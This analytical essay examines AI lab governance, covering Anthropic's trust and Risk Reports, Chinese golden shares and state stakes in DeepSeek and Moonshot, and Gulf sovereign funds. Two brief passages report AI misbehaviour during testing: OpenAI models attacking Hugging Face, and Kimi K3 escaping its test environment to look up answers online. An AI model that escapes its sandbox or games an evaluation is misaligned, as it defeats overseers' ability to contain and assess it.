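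Suppose tests show that a new model could help a small team build a biological weapon. If Anthropic concludes that its filters will stop such a team, Amodei and the officer can approve the report themselves. If it concludes that the danger is real but that rivals already sell models just as dangerous, the trustees also vote and can refuse approval.

This covers the argument that a company in a race is most tempted to use. But management writes the report, so it largely decides which argument the report relies on. An executive who wants to avoid the trustees has a reason to call the filters good enough. The reports also follow their own schedule rather than accompanying each release, so a model might already have millions of users when its Risk Report reaches the Trust. The policy requires an earlier risk analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, but the clause on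 the Trust's approval mentions only Risk Reports.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concluded that the new policy rests mainly on trust in the company, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He still counted the required approvals, including the Trust's, among the commitments that matter most.

In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the Trust's position again. The trustees can now demand an outside review of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly on training, tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards. These rights are valuable to trustees without technical training, who can ask an independent laboratory whether the experiments in a report are sound. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their answer may arrive too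 late for a particular launch.

The briefings are probably the most useful addition. A trustee who hears in March that a model is getting good at attacking computer networks can raise it with the board months before a summer release. The OpenAI directors who learned about ChatGPT from social media had no comparable arrangement.

These powers come from a voluntary policy, which the board can amend after consulting the Trust, though the trustees have some protection against losing their role because they elect most of the board. The Trust is not known to have refused a report or demanded a review, so for now its powers under the policy are nominal.

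### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave up immediate sales to the general public so that defenders could fix some of the flaws first.

In June, Anthropic temporarily withdrew two models, Mythos and Fable, amid a dispute with the Trump administration over the cybersecurity of its products, according to 杨's Chinese news report *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*. The pressure came from the government, so the withdrawal provides little evidence about Anthropic's own oversight.

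Under the company's policy, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally make decisions like these. The trustees were entitled to briefings by the time of the June withdrawal, but it is unclear whether they advised on either decision. The Mythos restriction also resembles what the founders had done with Claude in 2022, so the Trust need not have prompted it.

### Six weeks before the next training run

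On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic went public, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files someone would need to steal to run it.

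Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models' capabilities to safety and security work. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so most of the progress that leads to a stronger model continues too.

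The 14-day wait might matter more. The group predicts that if Anthropic kept it up as AI did more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates cover only the delay in dangerous capabilities, not what the reassigned staff might achieve. Making a model much harder to steal, for example, would be a benefit even if it delayed the model by only three days.

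A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a blatant trick. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders cannot yet tell which is right.

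The delayed training run is the closest thing at Anthropic to a documented change of mind. In October, Mowshowitz read the company's prospectus as meaning that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed a training run.

But there is no evidence that the Trust caused the change. In the passage announcing the delay, Amodei wrote "we recently decided" without naming the board or the trustees. He had also been arguing for a slowdown since September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He would not have needed the Trust to persuade him to accept a six-week delay. The trustees or their directors may have turned his general argument into a specific date, and if they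 did, board minutes would show it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic went public, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

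Amodei answered this kind of criticism in an essay twelve days later. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a race to the top, is to set an example of responsible practices and use competition for staff and customers to spread them. He denied that it is an attempt to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes a dangerous one. He conceded that the company had made many mistakes but thought its record supported the strategy.

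Anthropic's own evidence makes the accusation of racing hard to dismiss. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Amodei defends particular choices, such as the delayed training run, more convincingly than the overall direction. The statement's complaint about the lost commitment to pause is the most relevant to judging the Trust, because that is the one decision on which the policy required Anthropic to consult the trustees.

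### Could the Trust be working through the board?

The Trust's defenders can reply that it is supposed to work through the directors it appoints. Shah has described them as people who will make sure that Anthropic responsibly balances its duties to stockholders and to the public. On this view, the trustees choose careful directors, the directors ask careful questions, and managers who expect those questions bring better plans. A successful trust would then leave almost no public trace, so it is a mistake to look for a release that the trustees stopped.

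This is plausible, and good boards often work this way. But if the Trust has this effect, it should make some visible difference.

If the Trust has changed what Anthropic does, one sign would be directors whom investors would have been unlikely to choose. The directors in the table above don't clearly fit that description. The founder of Netflix and a former finance chief of Microsoft would be welcome on almost any technology company's board, and although Narasimhan has experience with regulators, he runs a large listed company. The Trust may have chosen them for their private views on AI risk, but it has not published its criteria.

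Anthropic also didn't grow steadily more cautious as the Trust gained seats. It held back Claude in 2022, when the Trust had no directors, and dropped its promise to pause in 2026, when the Trust had at least two. The restrictions on Mythos and the delayed training run came later. Competition became much fiercer over the same years, so the Trust could have made Anthropic more careful than it would otherwise have been, even as the company loosened its rules. This sequence of events doesn't support the Trust's defenders, but it can't settle whether the Trust had an effect.

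Better evidence would have to come from inside the company. The most useful would be a dated launch plan, a record of Narasimhan or Liddell objecting to it on the board's safety committee, and a later plan that met the objection. A vote in which the Trust's directors outvoted the founders on a release would be even clearer. Testimony would also help, as it did at OpenAI, where the public learned more about the safety committee from Zico Kolter's two sentences under oath about delayed models than from years of company statements.

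The best evidence of the trust's influence would come from a decision that cost Anthropic a lot of money. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly" (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). A director's request for another week of testing would be weak evidence if management was already happy to wait.

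The Trust has therefore used its power over the board, but nobody has shown that this power determined any safety decision. Anthropic could easily supply some of the missing evidence by stating in its next Risk Report how often its directors or trustees had asked for a delay, an extra test or an outside review since the last report, and how management responded. This would not reveal anything about how its models work.

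## What do China's special management shares control?

A special management share is China's form of golden share. A state body buys about 1% of a company or one of its subsidiaries and usually gets a seat on the board. The best-documented cases are at internet companies, where the shares give the state a say over news and social media. No special management share is known to have affected the training or release of an AI model. State funds have also bought ordinary stakes in model developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, but these came with no publicly known special rights.

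### From state media to internet companies

The policy began with a 2013 reform agenda from Xi Jinping's leadership, which proposed special management shares for media companies so that the state could give up its majority stakes without fully losing control. If the state owned 60% of a publisher, it could sell all but a 1% stake to private investors and use special rights attached to that stake to keep a say over what the publisher printed. Britain's golden shares, by contrast, had mainly served to block takeovers.

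In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, extended the policy to online news services, according to Sayari (2026), a corporate data company. The policy had been designed to help the state withdraw from media companies. But private founders had built most of the big internet platforms, and the state had no majority stake in them to give up, so the policy instead helped the state enter companies it had never owned.

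The regulator already had a fund that could buy the shares, the China Internet Investment Fund. It had set up the fund with the finance ministry in January 2017, according to 战投观察's finance column *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

### One percent of ByteDance

ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. On April 30, 2021, its subsidiary Beijing ByteDance Technology sold a 1% stake to WangTouZhongWen (Beijing) Technology. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021) lists the buyer's three owners as the regulator's investment fund, the state broadcaster China Media Group, and the Beijing city government's investment arm. The parties had agreed on the deal in late 2019, according to a Reuters report cited in The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*.

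The buyer paid 2 million yuan (about $309,000), according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance*. That price values the whole subsidiary at about $31 million, although The Information described ByteDance as the world's most valuable privately held technology company. Either the price was nominal or the subsidiary held very little of ByteDance's wealth, so the buyer is very unlikely to have wanted the stake for its dividends.

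The subsidiary mattered because it held some of the licenses for Douyin and the popular news app Toutiao (Yang and Goh, 2021). ByteDance cannot legally run these services in China without the licenses, so a small stake in a subsidiary that holds such licenses can be more useful to the state than a much larger stake in the parent.

The deal let the buyer appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, an official. The other two directors can outvote him under ordinary majority voting, but he can attend meetings, ask for documents and tell the regulator what he learns. According to The China Project, the Financial Times reported that he also has a say over business strategy.

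ByteDance already had a senior Communist Party official in charge of content. Sayari notes that its editor-in-chief, Zhang Fuping, was also the secretary of its Party committee. If the company took down a sensitive news story, an outsider could not tell whether Wu had asked for it, Zhang had ordered it, or staff had followed the regulator's rules.

The share also covers only part of ByteDance. The documented stake is in a Chinese subsidiary, and BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that ByteDance negotiated the terms and sold no stake in the holding company that includes TikTok. At a congressional hearing in March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Party controlled TikTok. Chew said no, and Crenshaw replied that the Chinese government held golden shares in TikTok's parent company, according to The Wire China (2023). Because the documented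 stake is in the subsidiary, it is poor evidence of Chinese influence over TikTok, though it doesn't rule that influence out.

ByteDance also develops AI models, including those behind its chatbot, Doubao. Reports on the stake link the subsidiary, now called Beijing Douyin Information Service, to Douyin and Toutiao. They do not show that the subsidiary's board decides when ByteDance trains or releases a model.

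The choice of subsidiary can affect which decisions a state-appointed director is able to influence. Suppose a Chinese company called Beihe has one subsidiary that trains models and another that holds its app licenses, and the director sits on the license company's board. That board has no reason to meet when Beihe starts a training run. The license company has to be involved when Beihe wants to put the finished model into its news app, so the director may hear of the plan and object. If Beihe instead publishes the model's weights, the license company may have no part in the decision.

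A special management share in a license company therefore lets its holder influence consumer apps much more easily than research. This is a serious limitation if a model could be dangerous before any customer uses it, as OpenAI's models were when they attacked Hugging Face during testing.

### Weibo, Alibaba and Tencent

Weibo, a social media platform similar to X, has an almost identical arrangement. A Chinese company called Weimeng holds its operating licenses. According to Weibo's Hong Kong stock exchange listing document, four employees of Weibo and its parent together own 99% of Weimeng, and WangTouTongDa (Beijing) Technology owns the other 1%.

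The employees hold Weimeng's shares because Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet companies. Foreign investors buy shares in an offshore company, which controls the Chinese license holder through contracts. Under this common arrangement, the state can buy 1% of the company that owns the crucial licenses without buying any of the shares that trade in New York or Hong Kong.

Weibo has told investors that the state shareholder can appoint one of Weimeng's three directors and veto certain content decisions and some future fundraising. The veto makes the share much stronger than a single board vote, because the other two directors cannot outvote the state's director on matters the veto covers, which might include relaxing the rules on political posts.

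A veto over content could in principle affect an AI product. If Weibo planned to let a chatbot answer questions about the news, the state shareholder might argue that this was a content decision and block it. It would have a much weaker argument for stopping Weibo from training a model that was good at breaking into computers, because that is hard to describe as a content decision.

Less is publicly known about Alibaba and Tencent. Oster and Osawa's *After Beijing Takes ByteDance Board Seat, Tencent and Alibaba May Be Next* (2021) described the ByteDance stake as part of an effort to increase oversight of all social media and news. The regulator has since taken a golden share in an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Sayari. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, but there is no public sign that this stake gives the state a vote on them. Press reports in early 2023 described talks over a similar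 stake in a subsidiary of Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat.

### Why a company might want one

Many American politicians see these shares as a means of state control. The Wire China reported in 2023 that the shares were giving Beijing more control over technology companies and causing concern in Washington. The share purchases at ByteDance and Weibo support this view. The buyers included bodies that regulate the internet or run state media, they chose companies that held content licenses, and they asked for board seats that no ordinary investor could expect with a 1% stake.

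But companies also have reasons to welcome the shares. A company that gives the regulator's fund a board seat may find it easier to keep or renew its licenses. It also gets a regular contact who can warn it privately about a problem before the regulator punishes it in public. When news of the ByteDance stake broke in August 2021, China was cracking down harshly on technology companies, NDTV reported. A founder who feared a sudden ban might have thought protection was worth giving up 1% of one subsidiary.

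These two views are compatible, since a company may want protection because the state has so much power over it. ByteDance could bargain over which subsidiary to sell a stake in, and it kept its global business out of the deal. It was probably much less free to refuse a sale, because the regulator that controlled the buyer's largest fund also controlled the rules for online news.

The insurance argument depends on politics more than money. A fund that spent 2 million yuan loses almost nothing if ByteDance does badly. But officials who supervised the company from inside might be embarrassed if the regulator accused it of serious failures, which gives them some reason to settle problems quietly. This could help AI safety if an official persuades managers to fix a dangerous model early, or hurt it if the official helps them keep an incident from the public.

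### Who owns the AI developers

The regulator's fund does not appear to hold a stake in DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, three of China's best-known model developers. The 战投观察 column lists six other model developers in the fund's portfolio, including the voice AI company Unisound. These stakes are not necessarily special management shares, since the fund also invests like an ordinary venture capital firm. In 2018 it led a 600 million yuan funding round at Unisound, which went public seven years later. Its purchase of a seat at ByteDance's license company for 2 million yuan was a very different kind of deal.

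A different body, the National AI Industry Investment Fund, has invested in DeepSeek and Moonshot. The industry and finance ministries set up the fund in January 2025. It has about 60 billion yuan (roughly $9 billion) and may invest only in AI.

| Developer | Known state holding | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (Doubao) | 1% of the subsidiary with Douyin and Toutiao licenses | Special management share |
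| Alibaba (Qwen) | A stake in one subsidiary | Special management share |
| DeepSeek | 0.28%, held by the National AI fund, plus later investments by state telecom companies | Ordinary |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Stakes held by the National AI fund and a social security fund vehicle | Ordinary |
| Zhipu (GLM) | Stakes held by local government funds | Ordinary |

All five companies have some state money. Two have special management shares in subsidiaries, but those subsidiaries are not known to make the companies' models. No special management share is publicly known at the other three, which mainly develop AI.

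DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control when the company first took outside money, in 2026. He led the funding round, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The National AI fund invested about 980 million yuan at a valuation of 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026).

The state fund's investment bought 0.28% of DeepSeek, which matches the registry record in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Most other investors invested through a partnership that held 8.52%. Tencent owned about a third of the partnership, so its indirect stake in DeepSeek was around 2.8%, ten times the state fund's.

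State bodies invested again in DeepSeek's second funding round, which raised nearly $16 billion and included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that corporate records list the telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. They too invested through a partnership, alongside Tencent and private funds. In such an arrangement, the partnership owns the shares and its manager normally casts the votes, so a state company with a large investment may have no direct vote at DeepSeek.

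Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, raised more than $3.5 billion in the summer at a valuation of $35 billion. Investors in the round therefore got about a tenth of the company, and the National AI fund got only part of that. Caixin, the more reliable source, describes the fund as a participant in the round, while the 战投观察 column calls it the lead investor, a role that often brings more influence over the terms. A fund linked to China's social security system also became a shareholder in July, according to Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026).

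Corporate records don't show that either investor received a board seat. When Moonshot changed its legal form on July 29, its founder, Yang Zhilin, became chairman. 李 (2026) reports in *月之暗面资本化进程提速* that the other two directors named in the change were also company managers. A private agreement could still give a state investor the vetoes over major corporate actions that venture capital firms often get.

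The National AI fund may also care more about progress than caution. The industry ministry helped create it to help Chinese AI companies grow, so the fund has little reason to ask for a three-month delay. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have delayed, changed or withdrawn a model because a state shareholder demanded it.

### Powers that need no shares

The Chinese state has much more power over an AI company as a regulator than as a shareholder. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI services to the public in China have had to follow the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, a developer needs official acceptance before it can launch a chatbot for ordinary users.

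If Moonshot wanted to open a new chatbot to the public and the regulator was unhappy with its answers, the regulator could delay its registration. Moonshot would have to change the model or its filters, whether or not the state owned shares in the company. If the chatbot later gave illegal answers, Moonshot would have to stop the output, correct the model and report the problem. In serious cases, the authorities can order a company to suspend the service.

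This power covers the same matters as a special management share in a media company, but it is stronger and applies to everyone. By default, it also applies before launch, because the company has to approach the regulator. A state director at ByteDance would have to find out about a launch and then persuade at least one colleague to oppose it.

The Party can also influence companies through internal Party committees. Chinese companies must allow Party members to organize, and at large companies the committee's secretary may also hold a senior job, as Zhang did at ByteDance. An executive who answers to the Party can raise a concern with colleagues at any time, without a shareholder vote or a formal order. This influence may well be important, but it leaves even less public evidence than a board vote.

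The state has also controlled ByteDance's technology without using its share. Sayari writes that the government acted to ensure control over TikTok's algorithm. Its clearest step was in August 2020, when it added recommendation algorithms to the technologies that companies need a license to export. The Trump administration was then pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, and the new rule meant ByteDance could not include its algorithm in a sale without the Chinese government's permission. The state's 1% stake was registered eight months later.

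### Political content and dangerous abilities

Most of these controls concern the output that models give the public. The 2023 rules ban, among other things, output that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system. A technical standard that developers use for the security assessment lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". Some of the other risks, such as discrimination and breaches of privacy, would worry regulators in many countries.

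Preventing a model from helping with a cyberattack is a different task from controlling what it says about politics. A chatbot that refuses every question about the 1989 Tiananmen protests could pass a test of political content and still write a working attack on a hospital's computers. Under the content rules, Chinese officials would have more reason to block a model that discusses Tiananmen freely but is useless to a hacker, although the first model could do far more physical harm.

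Reviewing political content and testing a model for dangerous capabilities also require different expertise. A former news editor can judge whether an answer about a political leader is acceptable. Testing whether a model can find an unknown flaw in an operating system takes security specialists, a controlled test environment and perhaps several weeks of work. A special management share that puts a media official on a board supplies expertise in reviewing content.

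The content rules are also weak against open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The 2023 measures apply only to developers that offer services to the public in China. A company can build political filters into its Chinese app, where foreign users of the weights never encounter them. Once people have downloaded the weights, neither a regulator nor a shareholder can take them back.

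China's regulators have started to address dangerous AI abilities more directly. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools that discover software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The government cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and core government systems. The rules would also apply to private companies, so the government again did not need to become a shareholder first.

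### Moonshot removes hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

About a week after China proposed those controls, Moonshot announced that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make it less useful to hackers. This was clearly a safety decision, and state investors had joined the company by then, so they could have had a part in it.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot found its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws during ordinary training, although nobody had deliberately trained it to attack anyone. The skill came from security material in the general training data and from security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed this material from both stages and kept general coding tasks.

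It then measured the difference by giving models the source code of real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. In each test, the model had three attempts to make the software run code that the model chose.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
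| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

In Moonshot's own tests, cutting Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills raised the share of tasks it failed from 9.5% to 19%. The cuts also put it below DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, so Moonshot gave hackers a much better free tool than the one it released in July.

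Moonshot argued that open models help defenders inspect old software that rarely gets a security review, but said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By that standard, a company may release a dangerous open model as long as stronger models are already available elsewhere. Anthropic's idea of marginal risk is similar, and both companies' limits will loosen as their rivals advance.

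There is no public evidence that the state's investors raised the subject with Moonshot, though they could have, since they had money in the company while it was developing the model. They also have no known right to approve a release. Moonshot presented the decision as its own, and AsiaOne's account mentions no shareholder.

Moonshot had other reasons to act. British and American government evaluators jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not prevent offensive use (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. K3 drew more scrutiny in August because it had escaped from a test environment to look up the answers online. Moonshot was also reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, and a major cyberattack using Kimi would have frightened investors.

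China's draft export controls are a more plausible sign of state influence than the shareholdings. They cover almost exactly the skills that Moonshot reduced, and their publication so soon before the announcement may not have been a coincidence. Still, Moonshot had probably made its decision before the draft appeared, because a week would have been very little time to remove data from two stages of training, retrain a model with nearly three trillion parameters and test the result. Officials may have told the company earlier what was coming, but Moonshot would have had to take a regulator seriously even if the state owned none of its shares.

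The special management shares therefore give the state only nominal power over AI safety decisions, and the ordinary state stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot are not known to give it any.

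## What do sovereign funds get for investing in AI laboratories?

State-owned funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore have bought into the leading American laboratories. There is no public sign that these investments, or the Chinese state's ordinary stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot, came with special rights over models. The funds' financial returns, however, are very large. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that Abu Dhabi's MGX had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake by the close of the company's first day on the stock market.

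### Who owns what

MGX has the widest holdings. The Emirati AI company G42 and the sovereign fund Mubadala launched it in 2024, and its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). It has also raised nearly $50 billion from outside investors for an AI fund (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

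| Investor | Laboratory | Known investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Already held a stake when it co-led the $30 billion round of February 2026, joined the $65 billion round of May 2026, bought more at the November listing |
| MGX | OpenAI | Co-led a $122 billion round in 2026, its fifth follow-on investment |
| MGX | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined the $13 billion round of September 2025 and both 2026 rounds |
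| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Invested in September 2025, led the February round with the American firm Coatue, co-led the May round |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined the May round |
| Kingdom Holding and Prince Alwaleed bin Talal's private office (Saudi Arabia) | xAI, through its owner SpaceX | 0.63% of SpaceX before its listing |

The Qatari dates come from Zawya, and the Singaporean dates come from two announcements, GIC (2026) for February and GIC (2026) for May. The dollar figures are for whole rounds because the funds rarely disclose their own share. In February, MGX was in talks to provide hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026). That would have been at most about 3% of the round, even though MGX is listed as a co-leader.

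The Saudi holding could have been worth up to $10.5 billion at SpaceX's listing, according to The Circuit's *Gulf wealth funds poised to profit from Anthropic, SpaceX IPOs*. It belongs to a billionaire's businesses, including Kingdom Holding, in which Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund owns a minority stake, so the state's interest is indirect.

When MGX joined Anthropic's February round, EnterpriseAM noted that it was unclear whether MGX's investments came with a board seat. No MGX board seat at any of the three laboratories has become public since.

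### Why a few percent can't hold back a model

Suppose a fund owns 3% of Anthropic's voting Class A shares. Class A has just under half of the general vote, so the fund has about 1.5% of that vote and no say over the four directors the Trust elects. At OpenAI its votes would count for even less, because the Foundation appoints the whole board. A fund that objected to a launch could complain to the chief executive. It could also sell its shares, but another investor would buy them and Anthropic would lose no money.

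A fund could try to negotiate for more than its votes provide, but American law discourages this. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It once reviewed only deals that might give a foreigner control of a company. The Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) put into effect rules that let it also review small stakes in companies, very probably including frontier laboratories, that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

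Latham & Watkins (2025), a law firm, lists the rights that bring a small stake in such a company under review. Any one of these is enough:

- access to technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, or the right to observe its meetings
- any involvement in substantive decisions about the technology or data

These are almost exactly the rights a fund would need to influence a safety decision. If Qatar's fund asked to see the results of Anthropic's tests for hacking ability before each launch, it might well be asking for nonpublic technical information. A right to approve launches would clearly involve the fund in decisions about the technology. The rules make no exception for a foreign investor that wants these rights to make a model safer.

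A CFIUS review takes time and can strip a foreign investor of its governance rights even if the investment is allowed. A full filing leads to a 45-day review, often followed by a 45-day investigation. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026), the committee's latest annual report mentions proxy agreements for the first time. Under these agreements, the foreign investor keeps its shares but hands its governance rights to someone the committee accepts. Emirati investors made 61 full filings from 2023 to 2025, more than investors from any country except China and Japan.

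The Trump administration's investment policy welcomes passive investment from all foreigners, meaning stakes without votes, board seats, influence over management or inside access to technology (White House, 2025). The administration also plans a faster review for frequent investors in 2027. The official in charge told The National (2026) that already knowing the investor would let his staff concentrate on the terms of the deal. A Gulf fund would therefore get quicker approval, but probably not more freedom to ask for a say.

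### Amodei's memo

In July 2025 Wired obtained an internal message in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

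This was a change for Anthropic, which had turned down Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. Amodei had written that year that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. He now argued that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He also blamed competitors for gaining an advantage by drawing ever closer to Gulf governments, and said Anthropic could not stop this by refusing Gulf money on its own.

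Amodei wanted the investments to be "purely financial", so that the funds would have no leverage, but he did not think this would fully work. *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) quotes him as writing that the implied promise of future money could give investors "some soft power, making it a bit harder to resist these things". He worried that the largest sums might not be available without further concessions.

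Qatar's fund invested within two months, and in February MGX added to its existing stake. The published voting structure gives these funds no rights that other stockholders lack. Anthropic therefore seems to have kept to the memo on formal rights, though the soft power he described would not appear in a charter.

Critics have looked for signs of Abu Dhabi's influence in Anthropic's public statements. *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (Biddle, 2026) points out that a policy paper Anthropic published in May warned at length about authoritarian governments using AI, above all China's, but never mentioned that Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. Anthropic should have addressed this contradiction. But the omission is weak evidence of influence, because Anthropic would probably have left an awkward shareholder out of a paper arguing that America must stay ahead of China even if nobody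 in Abu Dhabi had asked.

### Waiting for the next check

A fund can exert this kind of soft power without making a threat. For example, a laboratory might need $20 billion by June and expect a quarter of it from one fund. If its testers asked in April for two more months with a new model, the delay would weaken the sales figures the company was about to show investors. Its executives might overrule the testers without the fund ever hearing about the request.

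Private investors can have the same effect, so the effect depends on how hard a particular fund would be to replace. At Anthropic, no single investor was essential by 2026. More than two dozen named investors took part in the May round. The listing and a private share sale then left the company with about $117 billion after costs, according to Zinner, compared with $70.7 billion of contractual commitments due within a year. Its longer-term commitments are roughly $900 billion, so it may well need Gulf money again. But for now Amodei could risk annoying an investor, which was much less true when he wrote the memo.

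Anthropic's suppliers have more concrete leverage than sovereign funds do. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If a long delay made Anthropic miss a target, the company could lose access to some of that money when it needed it. No sovereign fund is publicly known to have similar terms.

### Data centers and access to models

Gulf states also own resources that laboratories need. The Baker Institute (2026), a think tank at Rice University, says the region is becoming a major center of AI infrastructure because of its natural resources and the capital they bring in. MGX backed the $500 billion data center project that OpenAI announced in January 2025. G42, one of MGX's founders, is building a huge computing cluster called Stargate UAE with OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

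Whoever controls such a site can favor one customer over another. In France, MGX is helping to develop a campus of up to 3 gigawatts where the French developer Mistral will get priority access. A host government also controls permits and the electricity supply. If OpenAI came to depend on Abu Dhabi for a tenth of its computing power, officials there could pressure the company over something unrelated to the data center.

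This could do more to limit how many people OpenAI serves than to determine whether it releases a model, because OpenAI could launch from computers elsewhere and ration access for a while. A host would have more leverage over a long training run, which is hard to move halfway through. The American government also has leverage over these sites, because the advanced chips in them need export licenses.

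An investor's government might also want early or special access to models, such as one that is good at finding flaws in software. In June 2026, Anthropic took its Mythos and Fable models offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Fortune (2026). MGX, GIC and Qatar's fund had all invested in the company within the previous few weeks. The funds may get favorable treatment in normal times, but their shares did not exempt them or their governments from the ban.

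### Has a fund ever asked for anything?

There is no public record of a sovereign fund asking one of these laboratories for a safety measure, opposing one, or changing a release. The closest is MGX's remark that Anthropic's May round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". Zawya's report on the Qatari investment describes the round's purpose in nearly the same words, so MGX was most likely repeating Anthropic's announcement. When MGX's board reviewed its holdings in October, it noted strong revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI.

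The timing of Anthropic's decisions is also weak evidence of investor influence. Its new safety policy, which dropped the old promise to pause, took effect twelve days after GIC announced the February round, but a rewrite of that size must have been under way long before, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason. In November the company delayed a training run eleven days after a listing in which MGX had bought more shares, which would be odd timing if investors had been pushing steadily for speed.

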